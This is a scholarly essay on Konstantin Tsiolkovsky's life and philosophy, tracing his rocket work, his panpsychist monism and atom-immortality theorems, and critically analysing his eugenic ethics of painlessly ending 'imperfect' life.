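# Tsiolkovsky's cosmic ethics and the elimination of imperfect life

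## Tsiolkovsky and his philosophical writings

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) was a Russian schoolteacher who worked out the basic mathematics of space rockets. Soviet writers later celebrated him as the father of space travel. He also wrote a great deal of moral philosophy. He held that all matter can feel to some degree, and that each particle of it lives again and again without end. He concluded that rational beings have a duty to rid the universe of suffering by letting "imperfect" creatures die out and replacing them with better ones. By imperfect life he meant creatures that suffer, cause suffering or lack reason, which included most animals, many people and, eventually, humanity as it now exists. He wanted them to disappear painlessly, usually by being prevented from reproducing.

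### A schoolteacher in Kaluga

Tsiolkovsky came from Izhevskoye, a village in Ryazan province, where his father worked as a forester. When he was about ten, complications after an illness left him almost completely deaf, and he had to give up school. From the age of fourteen he taught himself science from the few books in his father's library, according to a short Soviet biography, *Константин Эдуардович Циолковский* (1962). As a teenager he spent three years in Moscow reading in a public library. He lived on black bread there and spent the little money his family sent on books and chemicals, as Smithsonian magazine's *Konstantin Tsiolkovsky Slept Here* recounts from his own recollections. He passed the teachers' examination in 1879, taught in the small town of Borovsk, and moved in 1892 to Kaluga, a provincial capital southwest of Moscow, where he stayed until his death.

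His fame rests mainly on a paper of 1903 about exploring space with rockets. Its core is a relation between a rocket's gain in speed, Δv, the speed u at which gas leaves the engine, and the rocket's mass before and after it burns its fuel, M₀ and M₁:

Δv = u · ln(M₀ / M₁)

Because a rocket's speed grows only with the logarithm of its mass ratio, each further gain in speed takes disproportionately more fuel. Tsiolkovsky proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives a high exhaust speed. Hardly anyone noticed the paper at the time. The magazine was about to fold, and only a few copies got out before the print run was confiscated. In his chapter of Betts and Smith's *Science, Religion and Communism in Cold War Europe* (2016), the historian Asif Siddiqi nonetheless regards the paper and its sequels of 1911 to 1914 as the first fully coherent mathematical treatment of spaceflight.

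The Soviet story of Tsiolkovsky as a neglected genius rescued by the Revolution is only partly true. The secret police held him in Moscow's Lubyanka prison for several weeks on a charge of anti-Soviet writing. The historian Michael Hagemeister writes in *The New Age of Russia* (edited by Menzel, Hagemeister and Rosenthal, 2012) that the new government gave him a pension for life in 1921, but he remained poor and paid for his own research and printing. Official honours came only in his last years. Several of his children died young, two of them by suicide. He showed surprisingly little sorrow, which Siddiqi attributes largely to his philosophy, in which death is an illusion.

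The Kyiv Polytechnic Institute's website quotes a remark in which Tsiolkovsky calls the rocket only a method of getting into space, "not an end in itself", and says that people need a "cosmic philosophy". The institute presents this as something he wrote, but it more probably comes from a conversation that his younger friend Aleksandr Chizhevsky wrote down. A magazine first printed that conversation in 1977, and Hagemeister notes that a later edition differs substantially from the magazine version, so the exact words deserve little weight.

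Better evidence for the sentiment comes from 1911, when Tsiolkovsky wrote in a sequel to the rocket paper that life, intelligence and human improvement have no end. Hagemeister goes further and holds that the calculations grew out of the philosophy, which seems too strong. By Siddiqi's dating, Tsiolkovsky set out his full rationale for spaceflight nearly twenty years after the mathematics, and in 1911 he credited Jules Verne's novels with the idea of the rocket. One can say with some confidence, though, that by the 1920s he treated space travel as serving a moral end.

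### The booklets and the archive

Tsiolkovsky wrote far more on philosophy than on aeronautics, rockets and space travel. He published 68 philosophical works in his lifetime and left a much larger number unprinted. He began with *Nirvana* in 1914 and followed it in 1916 with *Grief and Genius*, which is about cultivating exceptional people. He continued to publish such booklets in Kaluga until 1931, at his own expense and in small runs. They soon became rare, though Hagemeister points out that the authorities never banned them.

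These writings matter most for his ethics or best show how unevenly his work was published. The dates come from Siddiqi's and Hagemeister's references, except the date of *Calm and Joy*, which comes from its own edition.

| Text | Date | Printing |
|---|---|---|
| *Nirvana* | 1914 | Booklet, 1914 |
| *Grief and Genius* | 1916 | Booklet, 1916 |
| *The Ideal Order of Life* | 1917 | Journal, 1998 |
| *Ethics, or the Natural Foundations of Morality* | Finished 1918 | Collected philosophical works, 2001 |
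| *The Living Universe* | Probably 1918 | Journal, 1992 |
| *Calm and Joy* | 1920 | Survives as a typescript with his corrections |
| *Monism of the Universe* | 1925 | Booklet, 1925; again with small changes, 1931 |
| *The Cause of the Cosmos* | 1925 | Booklet, 1925 |
| *Love for Oneself, or True Self-Love* | 1928 | Booklet, 1928 |
| *The Will of the Universe* | 1928 | Booklet, 1928 |
| *Scientific Ethics* | 1930 | Booklet, 1930 |
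| *Cosmic Philosophy* | 1935 | Magazine, in edited form, 1981 |

For works with a printing date after 1935, the date is that of the printing historians cite, and an earlier one might exist. Several other ethical pieces are harder to date: "Earthly Ethics", "The Rights of Matter", "New Ethics", "Theorems of Life" and "What to Do on Earth?". Neither Siddiqi nor Hagemeister mentions a printing of any of them in Tsiolkovsky's lifetime. But Siddiqi names only about a dozen of the 68 printed works, so their absence from his list is weak evidence that they went unprinted.

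The distinction matters because Tsiolkovsky was ready to send his booklets to strangers under his own name, while an archive text may be a draft. His *Спокойствие и радость* (1920), listed in the table as *Calm and Joy*, is an archive text, and its online edition reproduces the typescript with his corrections. He also published some of his disturbing ideas. Siddiqi quotes a call to fight "the procreation of defective people and animals" from a booklet of 1928.

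Few people seem to have read these works at the time. Siddiqi found no published comment on them in the Soviet media of the 1920s and 1930s, and no sign that the rocket engineers who admired Tsiolkovsky knew of them. Tsiolkovsky sent many of the booklets to the novelist Maxim Gorky, but nobody knows what Gorky thought of them. After the Second World War, Soviet editors printed the technical papers in quantity and avoided the rest. Publication of the philosophy increased in the mid-1980s, and in 2008 the Russian Academy of Sciences put his whole personal archive online.

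A website devoted to Tsiolkovsky offers his works in English and Russian, and also reprints the opening of Hagemeister's *Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and the occult roots of Soviet space travel*. English versions of his writings vary widely in quality, and some appear to be machine translations corrected by an editor. In KPI's English version of the remark about rockets, for example, Tsiolkovsky complains that people think "I'm busily about the rocket".

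Scholars' translations also differ, sometimes in substance. Siddiqi translates the title of one 1928 booklet as *Love for One Self or the Source of Egoism*, but the Russian phrase *istinnoe sebialiubie* means "true self-love", which Tsiolkovsky is recommending rather than diagnosing as a fault. The word *zhivotnoe* ordinarily means "animal", but Tsiolkovsky also applies it to the cause of the universe, where Hagemeister sensibly translates it as "living being". An argument that depends on the meaning of one word therefore has to rest on the Russian text. *Cosmic Philosophy* is available in a 2024 Russian edition, *Космическая философия*.

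### Monism, panpsychism and eugenics around 1920

*Monism of the Universe* is the fullest statement of his system that Tsiolkovsky published, and an educated reader in 1925 would have understood its title. Monism is the view that reality consists of one kind of thing, so that mind and matter are not separate substances. Many Russians learned of it from the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel, whose popular books mixed science with philosophy and circulated very widely in Russia. Tsiolkovsky owned two of them, in Russian editions of 1906 and 1913. In his version of monism, everything, including living bodies, is made of matter and obeys the same laws everywhere. If this is true, it is easy to believe that life has also arisen on other planets, and that what is true of suffering on Earth is true of suffering anywhere.

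Panpsychism is the further view that all matter has some degree of feeling. This was a minority view but not a disreputable one. The German thinker Gustav Fechner had defended it in the nineteenth century, and a Russian translation of his short book on life after death came out in 1915. Professional Russian philosophers also defended versions of it, among them Aleksei Kozlov, Lev Lopatin and Nikolai Lossky, who regarded everything that exists as psychic and conscious. Tsiolkovsky makes the more modest claim that matter is sensitive. He attributes this sensitivity to "atoms", by which he means indestructible particles smaller than the atoms of chemistry, and he thinks that such a particle is almost unconscious in a stone.

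Eugenics was the programme of improving a human population by controlling who has children. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, and by the time of *Grief and Genius* it was fashionable among intellectuals and some religious leaders in Western Europe and the United States, who took it for applied science. Readers then would not have connected it with the Nazi murders, which came later. Tsiolkovsky was not the only thinker to combine eugenics with panpsychism. Kozlov also cared about improving the human breed, and according to the philosopher James Scanlan, whom Hagemeister quotes, he argued that mediocre people could serve as "manure" for great ones.

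Tsiolkovsky took up the breeding of geniuses in the second philosophical booklet he printed, and twelve years later he was still calling for limits on who may reproduce. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Galina Sergeeva, a deputy director of the space museum in Kaluga, who told Smithsonian magazine that eugenics "was not a big part" of his philosophy, though she granted that he held similar views.

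### What he read, and the story about Fedorov

Tsiolkovsky acknowledged Verne's influence in print, and the evidence for Haeckel's is the volumes from Tsiolkovsky's library. Popular science was also widespread in Russia. The private publisher Soikin alone issued more than 80 million books, and translations of Verne, H. G. Wells and the French astronomer Camille Flammarion were widely available. Flammarion wrote about inhabited worlds, as did the Bavarian philosopher Carl du Prel, who applied natural selection to the heavens and expected human history to expand into the cosmos.

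The evidence that theosophy influenced Tsiolkovsky is more circumstantial. This esoteric movement, which Helena Blavatsky helped to found in 1875, promised to unite science, religion and philosophy and taught that beings evolve through ever higher stages. Tsiolkovsky's town, Kaluga, was its most important Russian centre after St Petersburg, and a press there had been publishing theosophical books since 1905. Hagemeister is certain that Tsiolkovsky knew this literature and lists phrases they share, such as "cosmic consciousness" and "citizen of the universe". Siddiqi also finds allusions to Blavatsky that Tsiolkovsky never acknowledged. Shared phrases do not show who borrowed from whom, but it is reasonable to infer that Tsiolkovsky drew on theosophy, since the books were on sale in his own town.

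Popular accounts mention Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) more often than any other influence on Tsiolkovsky, but his influence has the least evidence to support it. Fedorov was a Moscow librarian and Christian philosopher who taught that humanity's common task is to raise all the dead through science and settle them throughout the universe. He worked at the library where the young Tsiolkovsky read, which gave rise to the story that he mentored the deaf boy and gave him the idea of space travel. Smithsonian magazine repeats a version of this story.

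Siddiqi checked Tsiolkovsky's autobiography against the manuscript. In the version published in 1939, after his death, Tsiolkovsky "met" a library employee who turned out to be Fedorov. In the pencilled original of 1934–1935, he merely "noticed" him, and the passage strongly implies that the two never spoke. Siddiqi found no other mention of Fedorov in Tsiolkovsky's writings, published or private. Boris Vorobev, an early biographer who knew Tsiolkovsky well, reported in 1940 that, according to his family, Tsiolkovsky had learned of Fedorov as an adult, from magazine articles. The claim that Fedorov directed him towards space seems to date from a 1971 newspaper article.

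Tsiolkovsky could still have come under Fedorov's influence later through reading. A journalist, Konstantin Altaisky, claimed in the 1960s that Tsiolkovsky had told him of hearing about Fedorov's ideas some ten years after their publication, and Siddiqi thinks it more than likely that Tsiolkovsky knew of them. Both men wanted to subdue nature and move people off the Earth, but their ethics differed greatly. Fedorov wanted to bring every dead person back to life and considered each irreplaceable. Tsiolkovsky thought that the particles of the dead would live again anyway, and that it would be better if they did so in superior creatures.

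Tsiolkovsky and Fedorov have only recently been treated as members of one school. Siddiqi traces the term "Russian cosmism" to a 1970 encyclopedia article, probably its first appearance in print. Obolevitch (2007), in *Między nauką a metafizyką*, dates the term to the 1980s, which better fits its spread than its origin. The literary scholar Svetlana Semenova and others used it from the late 1970s to describe Fedorov's ideas. By the 1990s admirers had grouped Tsiolkovsky, the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and several others into a supposed national tradition, largely because their writings were similar. Siddiqi says that Tsiolkovsky never used the word "cosmist". He may have called himself a "biocosmist", as he does in a 1939 essay by the writer Lev Kassil. A short-lived anarchist group that campaigned for immortality in the early 1920s also used that name.

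## The atom that feels and never dies

Tsiolkovsky saw no need to raise the dead, as Fedorov hoped to do, because he believed that the part of a person that feels is matter, and that matter does not perish. He argued this in *Monism of the Universe*, which was printed twice, in runs of two thousand copies. He restated the argument as sixteen numbered propositions in *Theorems of Life (As an Addendum and Clarification on Monism)*, a typescript of 1928–30. It was apparently not published until 2001, and an English translation followed in 2015.

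In the *Theorems*, Tsiolkovsky calls anything that can feel happiness and sorrow a "spirit", though he does not believe in immaterial souls. His simplest spirit is an atom, and an animal is a complex spirit because it consists of atoms.

### The argument in six steps

The *Theorems* give most of the argument. The rest is clearest in the booklet *Scientific Ethics* (1930) and in "Earthly Ethics", a dialogue dated 5 February 1934.

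1. Any piece of matter can become part of a living body. Everyone now alive was once material inside the Sun. Only a dozen or two of the 92 chemical elements occur in living things on Earth, but Tsiolkovsky thought that elements turn into hydrogen and back again over time, and that life on other planets uses other elements.
2. Feeling belongs to the atom. Whales feel and so do insects, so feeling does not require any minimum mass, and he saw no point on the way down from humans to minerals where it could stop. How strongly an atom feels, and what, depends on its surroundings.
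3. An organism is a society of atoms. A cell taken out of an animal and put in a suitable medium goes on living and multiplying, so he counts it as a being in its own right. He says the same of the cell's parts, down to the atom.
4. Atoms constantly pass in and out of this society. The Volga remains the Volga although its water is different every year, and an animal likewise replaces its matter, by his estimate, hundreds of times in a lifetime.
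5. Between lives the atom is in inorganic matter, a state that he calls non-being. The atom does not feel this state, and for the atom it has no duration. Ten hours of deep sleep already seem to pass in a second, and in a dead body, he argues, time disappears altogether.
6. Time has no end and matter never stops mixing, so each atom enters living bodies infinitely often. The gaps count as zero. For the atom, its separate lives therefore join into one endless life, though it carries no memory from one to the next.

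In English, the second theorem is that no atom can avoid a "difficult" life, but the Russian table of contents uses *slozhnoi*, which here means "complex". The theorem is about atoms entering organisms, not about hardship.

"Earthly Ethics" is a conversation between Tsiolkovsky and a sceptic. The sceptic asks why animals feel so differently if everything consists of identical hydrogen atoms. Tsiolkovsky compares the atom to the membrane of a gramophone, the thin plate that vibrates to make the sound. The same plate talks, sings, plays music or merely makes a noise, depending on how it vibrates. He says an atom likewise contributes nothing of its own, and feels more in the brain of a complex animal because more is happening around it.

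The English *Theorems* compare the atom to a "still record" and a "playing record", probably because the Russian word *plastinka* can mean either a gramophone record or a plate. In the dialogue, Tsiolkovsky adds "membrane" in brackets to clarify which he means. A membrane suits his purpose better because, unlike a record with music in its groove, it stores nothing. In the *Theorems*, he explicitly warns against attributing memory, reason or consciousness to the atom itself.

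The sceptic then objects that an atom may spend only a month in a person before leaving. Tsiolkovsky replies that citizens also die or move to another state, yet France and England remain the same countries. He says an atom shares in the brain's memories of childhood as soon as it enters, though it never had that childhood, much as someone who has studied his country's history seems to live through it personally.

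### One atom from a star to another planet

An example with invented durations illustrates the fifth and sixth steps. An atom starts in a star, becomes part of a planet, and passes through a plant into a human brain. Much later, it enters one of the perfect beings that Tsiolkovsky thought already lived on most planets.

| Where the atom is | Elapsed time | Felt time |
|---|---|---|
| In a star | 5 billion years | None |
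| In the rock and sea of a planet | 3 billion years | None |
| In a blade of grass | 3 months | Practically none |
| In a person's brain | 1 month | 1 month |
| In soil, then a gas cloud, then a new planet | 10 billion years | None |
| In the brain of a perfect being | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |

The atom feels a thousand years and a month out of about 18 billion years, or roughly one part in 18 million. For the atom, the thousand years as a perfect being come immediately after the month as a person. The grass hardly counts because, in *Scientific Ethics*, Tsiolkovsky holds that life worth the name begins only in a brain, and that time in a plant, or even in a muscle or a liver, is close to non-being. A body like ours would expel the atom long before a thousand years had passed, but he imagined creatures sealed in a transparent skin, with chlorophyll underneath, that live on sunlight and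 never exchange matter with their surroundings.

In *Monism of the Universe* he calls the two columns absolute and subjective time. Absolute time is what a being that never slept or died would observe. If an atom's lives last d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and the gaps after them last g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, then

absolute time = (d₁ + g₁) + (d₂ + g₂) + (d₃ + g₃) + …

subjective time = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …

The second sum is infinite only if the atom keeps coming back to life. Endless time does not guarantee this, though Tsiolkovsky thought it did. Suppose that an atom's chance of entering a living body is one half in the first cosmic period, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. Its expected number of lives over all eternity is then one. The sixth step therefore also requires a universe in which the chance of life stays about the same. Tsiolkovsky believed in such a universe, without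 a beginning and much the same in every age. He also assumed it in *Citizens of the Universe* (1933), where he gives a particle of hydrogen trillions of years of existence and a particle of ether, the thin medium that physicists had once supposed to fill all space, decillions. On the scale he had set out two years earlier, a trillion is 10¹⁸ and a decillion 10⁶⁰. Astronomers now put the age of the expanding universe at about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years, and they expect the stars to burn out eventually.

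The zeros in the table are also a problem. In *Monistic Materialism*, a typescript of June 1931, Tsiolkovsky writes that non-being is a limit that nothing can reach, and that dead matter has an immeasurably small amount of feeling. But if an atom in a star or a stone felt even one millionth as strongly as an atom in a brain, 18 billion years of it would add up to 18,000 years of human feeling, and the thousand good years would be a small part of the total. His best reply is that an atom outside a brain has no sense of time, so nothing accumulates. That might be right, but then it is unclear in what sense the atom in the stone feels pleasure or pain at all, since it is hard to imagine a pain that lasts no time for the one who has it.

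### From some matter to all matter

*Monistic Materialism* makes the most explicit case for the second step. It argues that the hydrogen atoms inside living creatures rejoice and suffer, and that living and dead things consist of the same hydrogen atoms in different combinations. Combining atoms can make feeling stronger or more complex, but cannot create it. So the hydrogen atoms in a stone must also feel, however faintly.

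The first premise assumes most of what Tsiolkovsky wants to prove. People and animals rejoice and suffer, but he needs to show that the atoms inside them do too. The premise about combinations matters most, and he gives hardly any argument for it. Combinations do many things that single atoms cannot. Water, for example, can be liquid, though a single water molecule cannot. Tsiolkovsky concedes in "Earthly Ethics" that very small pieces of a cell lose the properties of the whole, just as one person does not make a state, so he would have to explain why feeling is different.

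The present-day panpsychist Galen Strawson tries to explain it. He argues that we can understand liquidity by learning how molecules move and attract one another, but that no description of wholly unfeeling particles would explain why some arrangement of them feels anything. If feeling cannot come from what has none, the particles must already have had it. This is a much better argument than Tsiolkovsky's. Its opponents answer that we may not yet know how brains produce feeling. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that matter contains something from which feelings can arise, not that atoms can be happy or miserable.

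Tsiolkovsky also argues from continuity. The twelfth theorem arranges nature on sixteen rungs, from mammals through fish, worms, bacteria and minerals down to a hypothetical single substance, and he asks where on this ladder feeling begins. One may call an animal's feeling a trillion times weaker than another's, he says in *Scientific Ethics*, but never a mathematical zero. However, a quantity can decrease without any jump and still reach zero. Tsiolkovsky thought that an animal's capacity for suffering depends on the number of its nerve knots, or ganglia. Call that number n, and suppose that feeling requires more than some minimum n₀:

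feeling = the larger of 0 and (n − n₀)

Feeling then fades gradually down the ladder, and the lower rungs have none. Nothing he says about the ladder rules this out.

His third argument in the *Theorems* is that dead matter reacts to heat, pressure and electricity just as living matter does. This uses responsiveness as evidence of sensitivity, which conflicts with a distinction he had drawn himself. In English extracts on a blog, plawiuk's *Konstantin E. Tsiolkovsky Monism of the Universe* (2021), he defines sensitivity as the ability to sense pleasant and unpleasant things, and insists that responsiveness, the tendency of every body to change under outside influences, is "something else entirely". He adds that every particle is responsive and that "we think" it is also sensitive. The translation is rough, but the distinction is a good one, and the mercury in a thermometer illustrates it.

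Haeckel had written that he regarded all matter as "endowed with feeling (pleasure and pain)". In the 1890s, Paul Carus quoted this in *Panpsychism and Panbiotism*, an essay in *The Monist*, and took a more cautious position. He rejected Haeckel's claim but granted that everything has the ability to live. Tsiolkovsky's first step supports at most Carus's position. If any matter can become part of an animal, then all matter is potentially alive, as Tsiolkovsky himself says in one of the extracts, but it does not follow that matter feels anything before it becomes part of one.

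### Many atoms, one person

If Tsiolkovsky is right that every atom feels, how do the feelings of countless atoms add up to one person's experience? Someone who sees a friend's face and hears the friend's voice seems to have a single experience that includes both. William James pointed out in 1890 that if twelve people are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence, none of them thinks the whole sentence, however close together they stand. Philosophers now call this the combination problem, and many consider it the most serious objection to panpsychism.

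Tsiolkovsky gives two answers, which do not fit together well. One is that a body needs a single will just as a country needs a single government, because two would get in each other's way. This explains how the body can act as one but not how it can feel as one, since a well-governed country presumably feels nothing beyond what its citizens feel. Tsiolkovsky more or less accepts this in the sixteenth theorem, where he treats the belief that each body contains one being as an illusion.

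But someone must be having the illusion, and his other answer is more promising here. According to "Earthly Ethics", all of the brain's activity pervades the atom at every moment. If each atom in the brain receives everything, each has the person's complete experience. This would avoid the combination problem, because nothing has to combine. But a human brain has something like 10²⁶ atoms, so it would contain up to that many subjects, all convinced that they are the same person.

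Brains do not seem to work like a gramophone, whose membrane can reproduce an orchestra because all the sound passes through it. The brain has no equivalent part. Signals from the eyes and ears go largely to different regions, and the immediate surroundings of an atom in one region carry very little information about what is happening in another. Tsiolkovsky relied on vibrations of the ether to reach every atom, but physicists have since abandoned the ether. An atom that feels only what happens next to it would have at most a fragment of the person's experience, and the fragments would still have to combine.

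Some panpsychists today suggest instead that when particles stand in the right relation, their feelings fuse into one. Others think that a brain gives rise to a new subject in addition to its particles. Nobody has worked out in detail how either would happen, though it would be rash to call either impossible. Neither would save Tsiolkovsky's idea of immortality. If the subject depends on how the brain is organised, it ends when that organisation breaks down, whatever happens to the atoms.

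Tsiolkovsky would do better with Leibniz's view that each mind is a monad, a single, simple, indestructible thing. M. N. Belgorodsky, who wrote the preface to a 1991 edition of *The Cause of the Cosmos*, thinks Tsiolkovsky drifts towards this view, because his atom starts to look like an indivisible person when he writes that "we" shall be incarnated again. Belgorodsky also accepts the testimony of clairvoyants, so one should not rely on him for much else, but this observation seems right. However, the fourth step rules out Leibniz's view, because if atoms leave the body within months, none of them can be the one that was there all along.

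### Whether the next life is mine

Tsiolkovsky knew that people would find this immortality disappointing. In *Scientific Ethics*, an imaginary Ivanov objects that after death he will be Vasilev, and so no longer himself. Tsiolkovsky replies that only the form has gone. He gives the example of a sleeper who dreams that he is Petrov, then Klimov, then a bear, and thinks and feels like each of them, although the same mass of matter is feeling throughout.

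He supports this with a thought experiment that anticipates a good deal of later philosophy. Nature or art makes an exact duplicate of Ivanov out of other matter. When this Second Ivanov is in pain, the first feels nothing. Since the two differ only in their matter, Tsiolkovsky concludes that feeling belongs to the matter.

The example does show that having the same form is not enough to make two people one. But Ivanov and his duplicate also have separate bodies with separate histories, and no process in one brain continues in the other. Any of these differences could explain why they do not feel each other's pain. After some years, Ivanov will also consist of largely different matter. By Tsiolkovsky's reasoning, that later Ivanov is a second Ivanov too, and the present one will not feel his pains either.

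Tsiolkovsky accepts this. In the fifteenth theorem, he treats the belief that the same being feels in a body from birth to death as an illusion. The spirit of childhood will not experience adolescence, he writes, and we fear the agony of death for nothing, because other atoms will undergo it. When the sceptic in "Earthly Ethics" says that this is hard to believe, Tsiolkovsky answers, "It is hard for me too, but the logic is irrefutable." The admission is to his credit, but a conclusion that its own author can hardly believe is also a reason to check the premises. The doubtful premise is that a person is identical with whatever atoms are in the brain at the moment.

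He also raises the objection that a dead person's matter scatters. His first reply, which he calls roundabout, is that the matter of everyone now alive was once scattered too, yet they came to life. This shows that scattered matter can form new lives, but not that any of those lives is Ivanov's. His considered reply is that the real bearer of feeling was always the atom, which does not scatter. But Ivanov has a great many atoms. One may end up in a fly and another in a perfect being, and the theory gives no reason to count either outcome as what happens to him.

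Tsiolkovsky does not settle which particle survives. In *Monistic Materialism* he provisionally chooses the hydrogen atom, and in *Scientific Ethics* an "atom of ether". Belgorodsky points out that Tsiolkovsky also believed matter had been growing more complex for an infinite time, which would make every known particle, including the atom of ether, composite and therefore breakable. In *Citizens of the Universe* Tsiolkovsky asks whether a truly indivisible atom exists and answers "Hardly so", yet a few lines later he says that a single "Self" exists only in such an atom.

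According to "New Ethics", the self persists between lives as an "I" without any properties, which acquires mental ones only when the atom joins an organism. John Locke considered and rejected a very similar idea in the 1690s. He argued that someone who has no consciousness of an ancient hero's actions is not that hero, even if he has the hero's soul or a particle of the hero's body.

The comparison with sleep does not solve this problem either. Someone who wakes in the morning finds the night short because she remembers the evening before. An atom that enters a new brain has only that brain's memories, so nobody can notice that one life has directly followed another. The atom never experiences its own absence, but that would be equally true if it lived only once.

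A present-day defender could concede that memory and character are lost and say that only a bare point of view continues, the fact that there is someone to whom things happen. This position is coherent, and no experiment could refute it. But it could support the other half of Tsiolkovsky's view only if such a point of view travels with an atom. If it does, a self-interested woman has good reason to care about the stranger or animal whose brain her atoms will enter next, and almost no reason to save for her old age.

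## From self-interest to a duty to remove bad lives

Someone who believes that her atoms will soon belong to a stranger or an animal can try to make sure that such creatures live well, or that there are no such creatures. Tsiolkovsky recommended both, but his most unusual proposals come from the wish that certain creatures should not exist. He argues for this most briefly at the end of "Earthly Ethics" (1934), once the dialogue about atoms is over:

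1. I live without end, in one form after another.
2. Some of these forms are bad, namely animals and "failed people".
3. As long as bad forms exist, I may take one of them and suffer in it.
4. It is therefore to my advantage that there should be none.
5. If their removal causes suffering, I may be the one who suffers. They must therefore disappear painlessly, and they will if they stop reproducing.

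He adds that self-interest also requires everyone to help the weak and not to hurt any creature that can feel. He describes the result as a morality that benefits everyone.

Even if we grant that the "I" in these steps is an atom, the fourth step leaves out an alternative, since a selfish atom would be just as safe if bad forms became good ones. Tsiolkovsky answers this for animals in his early *Ethics, or the Natural Foundations of Morality*, where he says that they might evolve into rational beings, but only after millions of years of suffering. This answer does not apply to sick or uneducated people, whom a doctor or a teacher can help within years. To justify denying such people children, he must also claim that their children would turn out badly.

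The argument also depends heavily on his view that no time seems to pass during non-being. If a cow is never born, the atoms that would have been in her brain stay in soil or air for longer. Preventing her birth might be worse for them if that wait were unpleasant or used up a limited supply of time. In his view, however, they go on to their next life without experiencing the wait.

### What changed between 1903 and 1934

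Tsiolkovsky wrote the first version of the *Ethics* in 1903, after what he calls tragic events, and later revised it heavily. In it he says that altruism begins as egoism enlightened by knowledge. Each atom, he reasons, lives the lives of all the Earth's creatures in turn, so it gains if they all do well. He first infers that people should be kind to animals and stop eating them, not only out of pity but also from the "higher egoism" of every thinking soul. But he then says he thinks an atom cannot enjoy being in an animal's brain, because an animal is not conscious of its existence as a person is, and he concludes that ideally there would be no animals.

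In the later essays Tsiolkovsky reaches nearly the same conclusion but supports it differently. In the *Ethics* he admits that self-interest is not enough to make people good. He adds peace of mind, the value of a good example, love for relatives, and love for a First Cause, a kindly power that made the universe. He says he has two faiths, one in the results of science and one in "the teacher", meaning Christ. In a note added in 1928, he wrote that the work reflected his thinking of 1903 and that his views had since changed.

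"New Ethics" (dated 1826 in the online edition, evidently an error for 1926) frames the argument in terms of probability. It argues that the more imperfect life reason destroys in the cosmos, the smaller the chance that the "I" will have to live it. The ideal is 100 per cent perfection, but the percentage of imperfect life rises again if reason stops destroying it.

In *Love for Oneself, or True Self-Love* (1928), Tsiolkovsky tries to show why what benefits me is also what I ought to do. He begins by claiming that self-love motivates everything anyone does. In his view, robbers, tyrants and the greedy rich are mistaken about what is good for them rather than too selfish, and he suggests calling their attitude "egophobia", or self-hatred. If he is right, morality only has to correct people's mistakes about their own good, not overcome their selfishness. But his claim about motives is doubtful,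 because people sometimes give up their own good for others. He replies that everyone is an egoist in the recesses of his brain, which no behaviour could disprove.

*Scientific Ethics* (1930) presents the same reasoning as the history of an advanced species on another planet. Its members first pitied one another, and then animals. They realised only afterwards that whoever harms others harms himself in his endless future. Even in Tsiolkovsky's own story, then, the argument from self-interest confirms a concern for others that already existed.

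"Citizens of the Universe" (1933) hardly uses the first person. It argues that all atoms share the same fate, so whatever is good for the universe is good for each of them. Tsiolkovsky now also asks higher beings to put all their strength into multiplying everything perfect as fast as possible. "Earthly Ethics", written a year later, returns to the first person. It mentions neither Christ nor a First Cause, so the duty rests entirely on self-interest.

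### The average life of an atom

Tsiolkovsky never wrote this argument as a formula, but the *Ethics* contains most of what one needs. He thinks that any two feelings can be compared in strength. If a toothache fades while a grief grows, there must be a moment when they are equally bad. He therefore represents pleasant feelings by positive numbers and unpleasant ones by negative numbers, and draws a life as a curve, with time x along the bottom and the strength of feeling y as the height. The amount of feeling between two moments is the area under the curve:

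amount of feeling = ∫ y dx

Dividing this by the length of the life gives its average welfare, w. Now let t be the felt time that an atom can expect to spend in each kind of life. Its prospect is then

prospect = (t₁w₁ + t₂w₂ + t₃w₃ + …) / (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …)

Time in stars, stones and soil does not appear, because t is zero there.

The values of t for the Earth come from Tsiolkovsky's figures. He estimated that each square kilometre carries about 200 kilograms of people, perhaps ten times that weight of livestock, and about the same weight of wild beasts and other vertebrates as of livestock. If atoms wander evenly through all this matter, an atom spends ten months in the brains of livestock and ten in those of other vertebrates for each month in a human brain. This relies on his assumption that the brain makes up a fiftieth of every body, which is far too high for cattle. The welfare figures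 below are invented.

| Creatures | Felt time | Welfare if animals are miserable | Welfare if animals are content |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | +5 | +5 |
| Livestock | 10 | −3 | +2 |
| Other vertebrates | 10 | −1 | +1 |
| Average now | | −1.7 | +1.7 |
| Average with no animals | | +5 | +5 |

Suppose that the animals are miserable and that people painlessly prevent them from breeding. When the last animal dies, the average rises from −1.7 to +5, but nobody alive is better off. The people are as happy as before, and the animals lived the same lives they would have lived anyway, except that they had no young. The only gain is that an atom leaving a human brain now has better prospects.

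The last column shows that the same policy raises the average even when the animals enjoy their lives, because removing any life below the average raises it. Tsiolkovsky might accept this, since he counts creatures as imperfect merely for lacking reason. In the *Ethics* he calls birds the happiest of creatures and still wants no animals at all. But if he accepts it, he cannot say that he is only sparing atoms from misery.

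Taken to its conclusion, the formula implies that the best possible universe contains only its single happiest inhabitant. Every atom would have to wait an extremely long time to be part of that inhabitant, but by Tsiolkovsky's reckoning the wait would do it no harm. He wanted a crowded universe and would have hated this conclusion, but he could hardly object to it on the atoms' behalf. He notices that his sealed creatures, by keeping their matter, leave less living time for other atoms. Asked whether those atoms suffer from it, he replies "Not at all", because they all live endlessly anyway.

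Adding people does help the atom while bad lives still exist. "New Ethics" calls for a thousand times as many people. If they are all as happy as those in the table, and the miserable animals stay as they are, the average rises to about 4.9, almost as high as it would be without the animals. So a selfish atom benefits nearly as much from breeding good lives as from ending bad ones, even though the animals suffer just as much as before.

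Tsiolkovsky would not have been satisfied with 4.9. In notes from June 1934, printed in English with *Cosmic Philosophy*, he says that the endless future of living things is secure only when nothing imperfect remains. He understandably wanted a guarantee, since an atom that has one bad life in a trillion will still have infinitely many bad lives if it lives forever. But seeking a guarantee is different from seeking the best average, and his universe cannot provide a guarantee, because he says in the same notes that new celestial bodies keep forming from the remains of old ones and that life keeps arising in the cosmos.

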